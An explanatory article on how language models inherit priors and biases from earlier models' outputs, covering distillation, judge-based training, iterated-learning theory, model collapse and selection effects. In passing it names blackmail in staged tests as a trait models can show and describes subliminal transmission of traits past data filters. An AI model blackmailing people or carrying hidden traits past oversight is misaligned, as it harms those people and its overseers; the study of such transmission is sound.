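# How language models pass priors and biases to their successors through training data

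## How one model's outputs become the next model's training data

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. To write, it picks one of those words, adds it to the text and predicts again. It learns the probabilities from example texts. People wrote nearly all the examples for the early models, but developers now also train new models on text that older models produced, and those older models had often learned from the output of models before them.

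Developers train models on earlier models' outputs to pass on skill, but the new models can also pick up *traits*. A trait is a measurable disposition, such as a political slant, frequent use of certain phrases, honesty, or a tendency to blackmail someone in a staged test. An *inherited trait* is one that a model has because an earlier model's outputs were in its training data. If two models share a slant because both learned from the same newspapers, neither inherited it from the other.

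### Three stages of training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook account, which begins with *pretraining*. The developer gathers web pages, books and code, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training maximises log P(next token | tokens before it), summed over the whole corpus. The resulting *base model* will continue any text plausibly, but it is not yet an assistant. It may follow a question with three more questions, as a page of exam exercises would.

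In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer trains the base model further on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own complete answers, called *rollouts*. Each rollout receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score can come from a program that checks a sum or runs a piece of code, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer.

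### Where an older model's text comes in

At each of these stages, an older model can now do work that people used to do. The model that generates training data is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on it is the *student*. *Distillation* trains a student to imitate either the teacher's finished outputs (*hard labels*) or its probabilities for each next token (*soft labels*).

Hard labels have the longer history in making chatbots. Self-Instruct (2022) started from a small set of human-written instructions and repeatedly prompted a model to invent new tasks, together with their inputs and outputs. The resulting SFT dataset contained very little human writing. In a more recent example, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) had Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, answer 200,000 maths problems once each. It discarded answers that broke off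 or fell into repetition, then trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the rest in a single pass.

Soft labels give the student more information about the teacher per word of text than hard labels do. Suppose the text so far is "If the pain lasts, ask your", and the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 0.7, "pharmacist" 0.2 and "mother" 0.1. A hard label is one draw from these, say "doctor", and training raises the student's probability for that word alone. A soft label is the whole set of probabilities. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(w) log [q(w)/p(w)], where q(w) is the teacher's probability for word w and p(w) is the student's; it reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher on every word. Over very many draws, hard labels push the student towards the same probabilities, but soft labels need far less text and also expose tendencies that seldom show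 in the teacher's sampled output.

Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) shows how extensively a commercial developer can train one model on another's outputs. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model for home computers, and its teacher is Muse Spark, Meta's frontier model. While Muse Spark was still in pretraining, Meta logged the scores of its 256 most likely next tokens. Muse Glimmer learned from those scores alone for the first 95% of its pretraining, and from the actual tokens in the documents for the last 5%. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta collected Muse Spark's rollouts from several reinforcement-learning runs and kept those whose reward passed a threshold.

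Meta then added *on-policy distillation*, in which the student generates the answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each step. This is meant to train the student to recover from its own mistakes, which it gets no practice in when it trains only on the teacher's text.

An older model can also act as a judge. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. As TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes it, the model first criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and the revised answers become training data. In the second phase, a separate model compares pairs of answers against the principles, a reward model is trained on those ratings, and the reward model then guides reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the resulting model was trained without any human data on harmlessness. Even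 if the model being trained in the second phase never trains on text the judge wrote, it can still pick up traits from the judge's preferences.

Synthetic documents are a newer addition. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that its model Claude generates data that can be used to train future versions of Claude. This data includes material to help a model learn and understand the constitution, relevant conversations, answers in line with the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers.

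A model's outputs can also enter its successors' training data without anyone planning it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives a crawling period from about 2018 to December 2025. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so the crawler could have collected three years of pages written with chatbots' help, though the summary gives no figure for them. Chat logs are another source because they include the model's replies. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and data from employees' use of model versions that were never released.

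Models also help select which human-written pages become training data. For the web corpus FineWeb-Edu, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings then selected which documents to keep (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*).

### Generations and lineages

A *generation* is one round in which a model produces data and the next model trains on it. A *lineage* is a chain of models in which each produced training data for the next. It used to be hard to show that a commercial model belonged to a lineage. That has become easier in Europe, where every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

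The most informative summary, OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, says that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It lists GPT-5.4 among the models that generated its synthetic data, along with specialised internal models and third-party models. GPT-5.5 was thus trained partly on GPT-5.4's outputs but didn't start from its weights. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 says only that language models generated some of the synthetic data, and that some of those were Anthropic models not on the market. Neither company says what share of the training data is synthetic text.

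Models are also trained on text generated by other companies' models. A training summary from NVIDIA for its Nemotron models lists DeepSeek-R1-0528 and five Qwen models, all from Chinese developers, as generators of training data. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corpus drawn mainly from selected Nemotron datasets. If the selected datasets include text from the DeepSeek or Qwen models, Motif 3 was trained partly on the outputs of models that its developers never ran.

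Researchers who study such chains distinguish two designs. In a *restarted chain*, each generation trains a fresh copy of the base model on data produced by the previous generation's model. In a *continued chain*, each generation trains the previous generation's model further. A model in a restarted chain can get its predecessor's traits only through the data, whereas a model in a continued chain starts with them in its weights and would need training to lose them.

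Developers of production models use both restarts and continuation. The Motif team used a preliminary fine-tuned model to find the decisions at which failed attempts had gone wrong, built corrected examples around them, and then restarted from the pretrained checkpoint with the enlarged corpus. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a fine-tune of an earlier model but that each later model in its family builds on it, which is continuation in terms of weights. A new flagship such as GPT-5.5 fits neither design neatly, because a newly trained base, unlike a fresh copy of an old one, is trained on a more recent web that includes text from earlier models.

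Developers can apply *filtering* to a teacher's outputs before training a student on them, removing examples that a rule or a judging model flags as showing a trait. Meta did this for Muse Glimmer when it excluded rollouts in which Muse Spark revealed its own identity, so that the student would not pick up "unintended identity behavior". Most checks on synthetic data target problems such as wrong answers or broken formatting rather than traits. A filter can also catch only what its rule or judge can recognise, so it can miss *subliminal learning*, reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in which a trait passes through text whose content is unrelated to it.

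### Priors and biases

The word *prior* has two uses in this field. In theoretical work, it is a probability distribution that describes how plausible a learner finds each hypothesis h before it sees the data d. Bayes' rule then gives the plausibility afterwards, P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h). For a trained model, it means the model's default behaviour when the prompt leaves the choice open. For example, a model asked only to name a city to visit might answer Paris six times out of ten.

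The two senses are connected in a learner that has seen no data yet. Its probability for any answer is Σ P(answer | h) P(h), the average of P(answer | h) over all hypotheses h, weighted by the prior P(h). So a default is roughly the observable effect of a prior.

What counts as the prior also depends on the stage of training. A base model's leanings result from pretraining and are the prior for SFT. Similarly, in a continued chain, the finished model's defaults become the next generation's prior, whereas in a restarted chain they reach the next generation only as data. A neural network does not contain a list of hypotheses with probabilities, so the theoretical prior is an idealisation for real models, and experiments are needed to test how well it predicts their behaviour.

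A bias is a prior that someone objects to, but the training objective does not distinguish biases from other priors. It adds the log-probabilities of a patient explanation and a slanted remark about taxes to the same sum, so the student becomes more likely to produce both. Developers who want a student to inherit its teacher's carefulness therefore rely on the same process that passes on the teacher's prejudices. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), a study of when distillation helps, lists the spread of teacher biases among the risks that its two-stage method does not resolve.

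### One habit over three generations

In a hypothetical example, model A ends 30% of its answers to health questions by telling the reader to see a doctor, compared with 5% for its base model. It picked up the habit during reinforcement learning because human raters slightly preferred answers that ended this way. Anyone with access to the reward data could find this cause in an afternoon.

For Model B, the developer pretrains a new base model and has Model A write 200,000 answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Checks remove answers that are wrong or unfinished. Suggesting a doctor doesn't make an answer either of these, so the habit stays in the data, and Model B ends up suggesting doctors at about the same rate as Model A. Meanwhile, users have pasted Model A's answers into forums and health sites. The developer's staff notice the habit, like it, and add an instruction to their written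 guidelines to suggest a professional when health is at stake.

Model C's base trains on a new crawl, which includes the forums and health sites. B writes the SFT answers for C with the guidelines in its prompt, and also judges C's rollouts against those guidelines. C tells people to see a doctor in 45% of its answers.

Model C's habit of saying "see your doctor" could come from the web text, since the base model now shows some of the habit before any fine-tuning. It could also come from B's answers or the developer's own instructions. Each of these sources may be sufficient, in which case removing one changes little and an investigator may wrongly rule it out. A proper test requires retraining C without each source and without combinations of them, which hardly anyone will pay for. Sorting the web pages into human and machine text would not easily settle the question either, because people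 wrote "see your doctor" long before Model A did. The original cause, a mild preference among A's raters, appears nowhere in C's training files.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real habit that partly fits this pattern. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's investigation pointed to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. When staff compared answers to the same tasks, the reward for that personality tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. Staff then searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many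 examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good, because it rests on like-for-like comparisons. The evidence that the habit then passed to GPT-5.5 through the SFT data is weaker. That data contained goblins, so the habit could have spread that way, but OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without those examples, so nobody can tell how much of the habit came from them. This case was also easy to investigate, because the word was rare and OpenAI had all the rewards, rollouts and training files. Even so, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it also added a line to the prompt to reduce mentions of goblins.

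## Theory: what repeated learning does to a learner's prior

Cognitive scientists developed the theory of such chains before large language models existed, to explain why human languages have so much in common. Every child learns to speak from people who once learned the same way, so features that are easy to learn may spread over the generations even if nobody intends it. This process is called *iterated learning*. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what it leads to if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Their proofs don't depend on the data being language, and Griffiths and Kalish suggest legends, religious concepts and social norms as other cases. Whether the proofs also cover language models depends on how closely training resembles the learning they assume.

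### One learner after another

In the basic model, each generation has one learner. It receives data d from the previous learner and uses Bayes' rule to turn its prior P(h) into a *posterior*, the plausibility of each hypothesis h once the data are in:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d), where P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h), summed over all hypotheses.

The learner picks one hypothesis, produces new data from it and passes that data to the next learner. All learners have the same prior and know how probable each possible set of data is under each hypothesis.

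A learner can pick a hypothesis in two natural ways. A *sampling* learner draws one at random according to the posterior, so it picks a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.7 seven times in ten. A *maximising* learner always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Most of the disagreement about what theory predicts for language models comes from this choice.

Take a case with two hypotheses and one letter of data per generation. A learner that holds hypothesis A produces "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2. Under hypothesis B the probabilities are the other way round. (The letter "a" could stand for an answer that tells the reader to see a doctor, and "b" for one that doesn't.) Let the prior for A be 0.6. The posterior for A is then:

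- after "a": 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857
- after "b": 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.273

### Sampling learners return to the prior

If the previous learner held A, a sampling learner picks A with probability 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 ≈ 0.740. If the previous learner held B, it picks A with probability 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 ≈ 0.390. In the long run, the share x of learners that hold A must satisfy x = 0.740x + 0.390(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6, the prior probability of A.

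This holds for any set of hypotheses. Suppose learner n − 1 holds each hypothesis j with its prior probability P(j). Learner n then receives data d with probability Σ P(d | j) P(j), which is the P(d) in Bayes' rule. So the probability that learner n picks hypothesis i, summed over all the data it might receive, is

Σ P(i | d) P(d) = Σ [P(d | i) P(i) / P(d)] P(d) = P(i) Σ P(d | i) = P(i).

P(d) cancels, and the last sum is 1 because a learner that holds i must produce some data. So once the chain reaches the prior distribution, it stays there.

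Griffiths and Kalish need one more condition to show that a chain also converges to the prior from any starting point. Roughly, the chain must be able to move from any hypothesis to any other. If A only ever produced "a" and B only ever produced "b", each learner would copy its predecessor and the chain would stay where it began. When the condition holds, the gap to the prior shrinks geometrically. A chain that starts at B has a 0.39 probability of being at A after one generation, 0.53 after two, 0.57 after three and 0.59 after four.

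Intuitively, the first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior shapes learning at every generation. Human chains can converge just as fast. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which participants converged on rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever data the chain started from.

"Settles at 0.6" means that each lineage keeps switching between A and B and spends 0.6 of its generations at A. A long chain of sampling learners loses the influence of the first teacher but does not amplify the learners' bias. If the learners lean slightly towards A, the chain also leans only slightly towards A.

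### Maximising learners can exaggerate the prior, or ignore it

A maximising learner with a prior of 0.6 picks A after "a" and B after "b", because A's posterior probability is above one half after "a" (0.857) and below it after "b" (0.273). The chain is therefore as likely to move from A to B as from B to A, so it spends half its time at each and the prior has no effect on that split.

If the prior for A is raised to 0.85, the posterior for A after "b" becomes 0.17 / 0.29 ≈ 0.586, so A is still more probable than B despite the contrary evidence. Maximising learners therefore pick A whatever they receive, and B disappears after one generation. Sampling learners with the same prior still pick B about 41% of the time after a "b".

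| Prior for A | Learner | Probability of A if predecessor held A | Probability of A if predecessor held B | Long-run share of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | sampling | 0.740 | 0.390 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | maximising | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | sampling | 0.883 | 0.661 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | maximising | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The long-run share switches at a prior of 0.8. It is 0.5 when the prior is 0.79 and 1 when the prior is 0.81.

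In the example, then, maximising understates a prior of 0.6 and overstates one of 0.85. Exaggeration becomes more common when the hypotheses partly agree. Griffiths and Kalish consider two languages that give the same answer on a share s of inputs, with an error rate ε. On those shared inputs the data carry no information about which language is in use, so a maximising learner falls back on its prior and picks the favoured language every time. As long as ε is smaller than the prior of the other language, the long-run share of the favoured one is

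(s + (1 − s)ε) / (s + 2(1 − s)ε).

With half the inputs shared and a 5% error rate, this comes to about 0.95. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same whether learners give the language a prior probability of 0.51 or 0.94. A weak prior can therefore look like a strong one, and nobody could infer the prior's strength from the finished chain.

### More data, more teachers

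Sampling learners who each receive ten letters instead of one still converge to the prior, but much more slowly. With a prior of 0.6 on A and one letter per generation, each generation leaves 35% of the previous gap to the prior. With ten letters, it leaves 95%, because a learner can nearly always tell from ten letters which hypothesis the previous learner held. If both chains start at B, the probability of A after five generations is 0.597 with one letter and 0.139 with ten.

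For maximising learners, the amount of data also changes the long-run result. With a prior of 0.85 and two letters per generation, a learner who sees two "b"s picks B, and the long-run share of A drops from 1 to 0.9. Griffiths and Kalish found the same effect in a simulation with 260 small languages, four of which built their words systematically from parts. The prior gave those four languages half of the total probability. When maximising learners received only one or two examples each, only the four systematic languages appeared. Arbitrary languages appeared with three examples and were more common with ten. In chains of sampling learners, the number of examples did not affect how often each language appeared.

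Real learners usually have more than one teacher. If each learner in a large population still learns from only one member, the share of the population that holds each hypothesis converges in the same way. The outcome can differ when one learner's data come from several teachers. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated sampling learners who choose between two grammars, with an error rate of 5% and a prior of 0.6 for the first grammar. The population started evenly split. When each utterance could come from a different teacher, the share of the first grammar ended at 0.822 with two utterances per learner and at 0.983 with three. Even with a nearly neutral prior of 0.51, it ended at 0.978 with three utterances.

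This happens because Smith's learner must choose one grammar to explain everything it hears, even when the data come from a mix of grammars. If two of three utterances fit the first grammar, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, although the utterances split only two to one. Learners therefore pick the majority grammar far more often than its share of the data justifies, and the majority grows. The outcome now also depends on the starting mix. With a prior of 0.6 for the first grammar and three utterances, that grammar won if it began with more than about 45% of the population. Otherwise, the less favoured grammar took over.

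So with several teachers, the outcome depends not only on the prior but also on how much data each learner gets, how many sources it comes from, and who was in the majority at the start. Smith notes that the original result might return if learners understood that their data came from several people. This matters for language models because they don't have to explain the whole web with one grammar, and can learn that forum posts and encyclopedia articles differ. It is unclear how far this protects them from the majority effect, particularly when text has no visible sign of which model wrote it.

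### From human learners to language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) applies this framework to language models. In the *imitation* phase, a model learns from its predecessor's data. In the *transmission* phase, the model, a maximiser, takes the most probable hypothesis and generates data for the next model. The paper adds an *interaction* phase between the two, in which the model tries out what it has learned on a task, or somebody filters or re-ranks its outputs. In the idealised version, this phase rules out every hypothesis that fails the task, leaving a permitted set.

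They offer two propositions. The first is that after enough generations all the probability sits on one hypothesis, a stationary point of the prior such as a local maximum, within the permitted set. The poster on which Ren and colleagues summarise the work is bolder and names the permitted hypothesis with the highest prior. If this is right, small biases grow until they crowd out everything else, and the interaction phase is the means of steering which bias wins. (The effect of selecting outputs by a preference is a subject of its own.)

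The second proposition links this to *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If a model with the same prior wrote the examples, continuing them amounts to choosing the most probable hypothesis and generating from it.

The first proposition can't be true as generally as it sounds, because in the two-letter example with a prior of 0.6, maximising learners spend half their time at B forever. Ren and colleagues assume that each generation passes on enough samples, but more samples don't help here. With eleven letters per generation, the split is still even, and each learner keeps its predecessor's hypothesis about 99% of the time. The second proposition is in tension with the first for a similar reason. Its proof needs enough examples to identify the hypothesis that produced them, but with that many examples the next model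 copies its predecessor and the prior hardly matters. Amplification requires data that leave some doubt about the hypothesis. Ren and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their appendix, where they note that too many samples per generation slow the chain down.

Their experiments are therefore more informative than their proofs. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7b solved a puzzle in which certain objects switch on a light. A rule labels each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. A model read some examples, stated a rule and wrote new examples for the next model. The researchers computed each rule's probability from the model's token probabilities. Over the generations, the distribution narrowed until a single rule had nearly all the probability.

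They then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a line to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. The line is irrelevant to the puzzle, but it makes the model more likely to write "screen: off". Because it appeared in every generation's prompt, it acted like a shared prior. They tried six strengths of this bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the screen's role, the probability that the screen was "off" came close to 1 in five of the six chains. Stronger evidence reduced the bias's effect, as one would expect from Bayes' rule.

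The interaction phase helped most when the check was reliable. Each chain began with eight examples, and the target was a final rule that fitted all eight and also had the screen "off". Without any check, the newer GPT-3.5's final rules got 5.6 of the examples right on average, and none of its chains reached the target. When an external program tested each proposed rule, 55% did. When the models had to check their own rules, the newer GPT-3.5 rose from zero to 35%, but Claude 3 Haiku fell from 30% to 15%. These percentages come from only ten target rules, so the smaller differences mean little.

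In another experiment the models invented acronyms, 20 per generation, and the bias was their preference for common words. Ren and colleagues counted a word as "easy" if it ranked in the 60,000 most frequent. Chains that began with four to ten easy acronyms out of 20 ended with 93% to 98% easy ones, and the chain that began with two ended at 44%. When a filter let through only hard examples, the final share of easy acronyms was between 22% and 50%. The filter slowed the drift, but the share fell below its starting level from only one of the five starting points, although Ren and colleagues describe the filter as having that effect.

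Only their last experiment changed a model's weights. They trained Llama-2-7B by on-policy DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In each round the model wrote several answers, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became training data. The answers grew much longer than those from the supervised baseline or from a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers limited this growth and kept helpfulness high, but a harsher instruction reduced helpfulness.

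Ren and colleagues rightly count this as bias amplification, but it's poor evidence for the theory of priors because the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's bias from that of the model's prior. Language-model judges are known to favour long answers. A judge with that bias would make the answers longer each round even if the model being trained had no bias towards length.

### Reading out a model's prior

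If a chain of sampling learners ends at the prior, a researcher can run a chain to find out what the prior is. Psychologists had done this with people for years. In 2025, Zhu and Griffiths tried it on GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They asked, for instance, what age a random 20-year-old man might reach. If GPT-4 answered 65, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 65, say 51, and asked again about a man of that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question at temperature 1, where a model samples from its unaltered probabilities.

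The answers took between one round (coin flips) and eleven (film revenues) to stop shifting. For everyday quantities such as lifespans and baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched those people give in the same procedure, though its answers often varied less. For coins, GPT-4 ended up with a U-shaped prior, as people do, with most of the probability near "always heads" or "always tails". The method also produced estimates that a model may decline to give when asked directly, such as a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI.

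Zhu and Griffiths tested whether the chains had found GPT-4's prior about how strongly one thing causes another. They put the elicited prior into a Bayesian model and used it to predict GPT-4's answers to further questions. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one. With a flat prior, which favours no causal strength over another, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72. The elicited prior was therefore slightly better than the flat one, though its average error for preventive causes was slightly larger (0.27 against 0.26).

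Zhu and Griffiths' argument requires GPT-4 to be a sampling learner, while Ren and colleagues' argument requires the same kind of model, doing the same kind of in-context learning, to be a maximising one. They can't both be right about the same task. If GPT-4 maximises, the final distribution isn't its prior. In the two-letter example, priors of 0.6 and 0.79 would both come out as 0.5. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) addresses this problem by returning to the proportion task to separate models that answer stochastically from those that answer deterministically. Whether a model samples or maximises may well differ by model, task and temperature.

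### How well the theory fits training

Most of this evidence comes from in-context chains, in which a network with fixed weights responds to examples in its prompt. These chains can reveal the network's biases, which is useful because a restarted chain would start from those biases each time. But they can't show how much of a teacher's trait ends up in a student's weights. In Zhu and Griffiths's chains, the researchers drew the data for the next round from distributions they had chosen, rather than having GPT-4 write them.

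Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, is not exact Bayesian inference either. Griffiths and Kalish note that it can count as a form of maximising, but this doesn't imply that trained lineages exaggerate their priors. The hypothesis selected by training is a whole set of weights, and one set can encode "mention a doctor in 30% of health answers". The two-letter example allowed only rates of 80% and 20%, but a real student can learn any rate in between, so it can match its teacher closely instead of jumping to an extreme.

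How much of a teacher's habit survives depends on the amount of training data, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a base model recommends a doctor in 5% of health answers and its teacher does so in 30%, and suppose the base model's habit weighs as much as 100 training examples. A student trained on 100 of the teacher's health answers ends up halfway between them, at 17.5%. After three generations of a restarted chain, the rate is 8%, close to the base model's. With 10,000 health answers per generation, the rate after three generations is still above 29%. Nobody knows how many examples a real base model's habits are worth, and the number surely differs between traits. But supervised fine-tuning sets can contain hundreds of thousands of answers, so for a habit that appears often, the theory gives more reason to expect faithful copying than a quick return to the base model. The prior should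 matter most for behaviour that rarely appears in the data.

Ren and colleagues note that, in practice, developers usually stop training before the model has fully learned its examples, which gives the prior more weight than the number of examples would suggest. They argue that the trends should still hold because every training method they consider makes the predecessor's data more probable. This is a reasonable argument for the direction of the effect, but it is little help in estimating the speed.

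The assumption of a shared prior is more problematic. A restarted chain satisfies it, but in a continued chain the prior changes with every generation, and nothing draws the chain back to the original base model. Ren and colleagues saw the same trends in chains that mixed GPT-3.5 with Claude 3, but the two models have similar biases, so this is a weak test of what happens when priors differ. A commercial lineage departs further from the theory when each new base model trains on web data that contains its predecessors' text. The chain's own output then changes the prior, and the convergence proofs don't apply to a changing prior.

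## Theory: how selection and fresh data change a trait over generations

Models converge to the prior only if it pulls every generation in the same direction. Other theorists leave the prior out and assume that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A trait then becomes more or less common only because of which examples enter that data. This depends partly on chance and more on selection, while text from outside the lineage can keep a trait near its original frequency.

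### Rare outputs disappear by chance

Suppose a model shows a trait in 1% of its answers and the next model trains on 100 of them. The probability that none of the 100 shows the trait is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In that case, the next model never produces it, and neither does any later one. If two of the 100 show it, the trait's share doubles to 2%.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of *model collapse* on this kind of loss. Rare outputs tend to disappear first, because an output with a probability below 1/M appears less than once on average in a training set of M examples. Once an output's share reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there, so a chain in which each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs eventually produces a single output. The probability that a given output is the one that remains equals its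 original share. A trait that starts at 1% therefore takes over in one lineage in a hundred, on average, and dies out in the rest.

The average across lineages stays at 1% throughout, so a chart of averages would look reassuring. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single lineage, since nobody can afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

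A trait can take a very long time to take over by chance, though. With 10,000 answers per generation, a trait that starts at 1% will typically still be between 0.7% and 1.3% after ten generations, but a trait that starts in one answer out of 100,000 has a 90% chance of vanishing in the first generation. So chance can easily eliminate rare behaviour but hardly affects a common habit like "see your doctor".

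Shumailov and colleagues also proved, for continuous data, that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the curve's width shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Real networks add further errors because they can't represent every distribution and training doesn't find the perfect fit.

Their language-model experiment used Wikipedia text and OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Performance on the original text fell when each generation trained only on its predecessor's output, but only slightly when each training set kept a random 10% of the original. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This also favoured common text over rare text in every generation.

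### Keeping the original data

These proofs assume that each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with a chain in which data accumulate, so that each model trains on the original data plus everything its predecessors wrote. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch in every generation, on short children's stories. Replacing the stories made the error on held-out stories grow over the generations. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so even the first generation had a machine for a teacher.)

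Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Each generation fits d coefficients to T data points with noise variance σ², and the expected test error of the nth model is

- with replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n
- with accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if new data replaces the old, and 1.55 times if the data accumulates. The nth batch makes up 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise has 1/n the effect on the fit and adds 1/n² of the first model's squared error. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the error still grows without limit, roughly as log n.

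Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't repair it, since the noise from early generations stays in the data. Rare features can still disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between faces but lost details such as glasses.

Much of the dispute since then has been about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same chart, in which an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away all their earlier data,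 but that the loss of rare content is a serious threat. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so this assessment isn't neutral, but the point about definitions is easy to check and holds up.

By 2026, theorists broadly agree that full replacement degrades models and that accumulation keeps the error within a limit, though *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation needs some regularity conditions. They still disagree about how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) puts the amount higher than earlier work implied. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reports that the human share can shrink towards zero when the task is to estimate a bell curve. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds no extra benefit from accumulation if each generation's sample is larger than the last. These results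 concern different simplified models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and none gives a percentage that a developer could use. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays the argument that models may get worse first at languages with little text online, because those languages are rare in the data.

Some of the evidence for fast collapse may be an artifact of a software setting. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that a common text-generation program, given one fixed random seed, reuses the same random draws for every prompt in every generation. In one model, this reuse cut the fraction of distinct four-word sequences from 0.98 to 0.15 within three generations. With a separate seed for each prompt, the fraction stayed above 0.99. With separate seeds, five of the eight models they tested drifted only slowly, as the theory predicts, but the other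 three still became incoherent.

### How a small preference compounds

In practice, unlike in the chains above, people and programs select outputs before the next model trains on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per prompt. Users enlarge their favourite, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. A model that trains on JourneyDB learns the users' taste without being given any ratings.

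Their mathematical version draws K outputs from the current model. A person, or a judging model, then picks output xₖ with probability

e^r(xₖ) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)],

where r(x) is the *reward*, a number for how much the chooser likes x. The next model trains on the picks. With many candidates, the denominator is nearly the same in every pool, so it only rescales the result. An output's share among the picks is then proportional to how often the model produces it times e^r(x):

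pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) e^r(x) / Σ pₜ(y) e^r(y), summed over all outputs y.

Now suppose that outputs with a certain trait have a reward higher by Δ than those without it. Dividing the first group's share by the second's cancels the denominator, which leaves

oddsₜ₊₁ = e^Δ × oddsₜ, and therefore oddsₜ = e^(tΔ) × odds₀.

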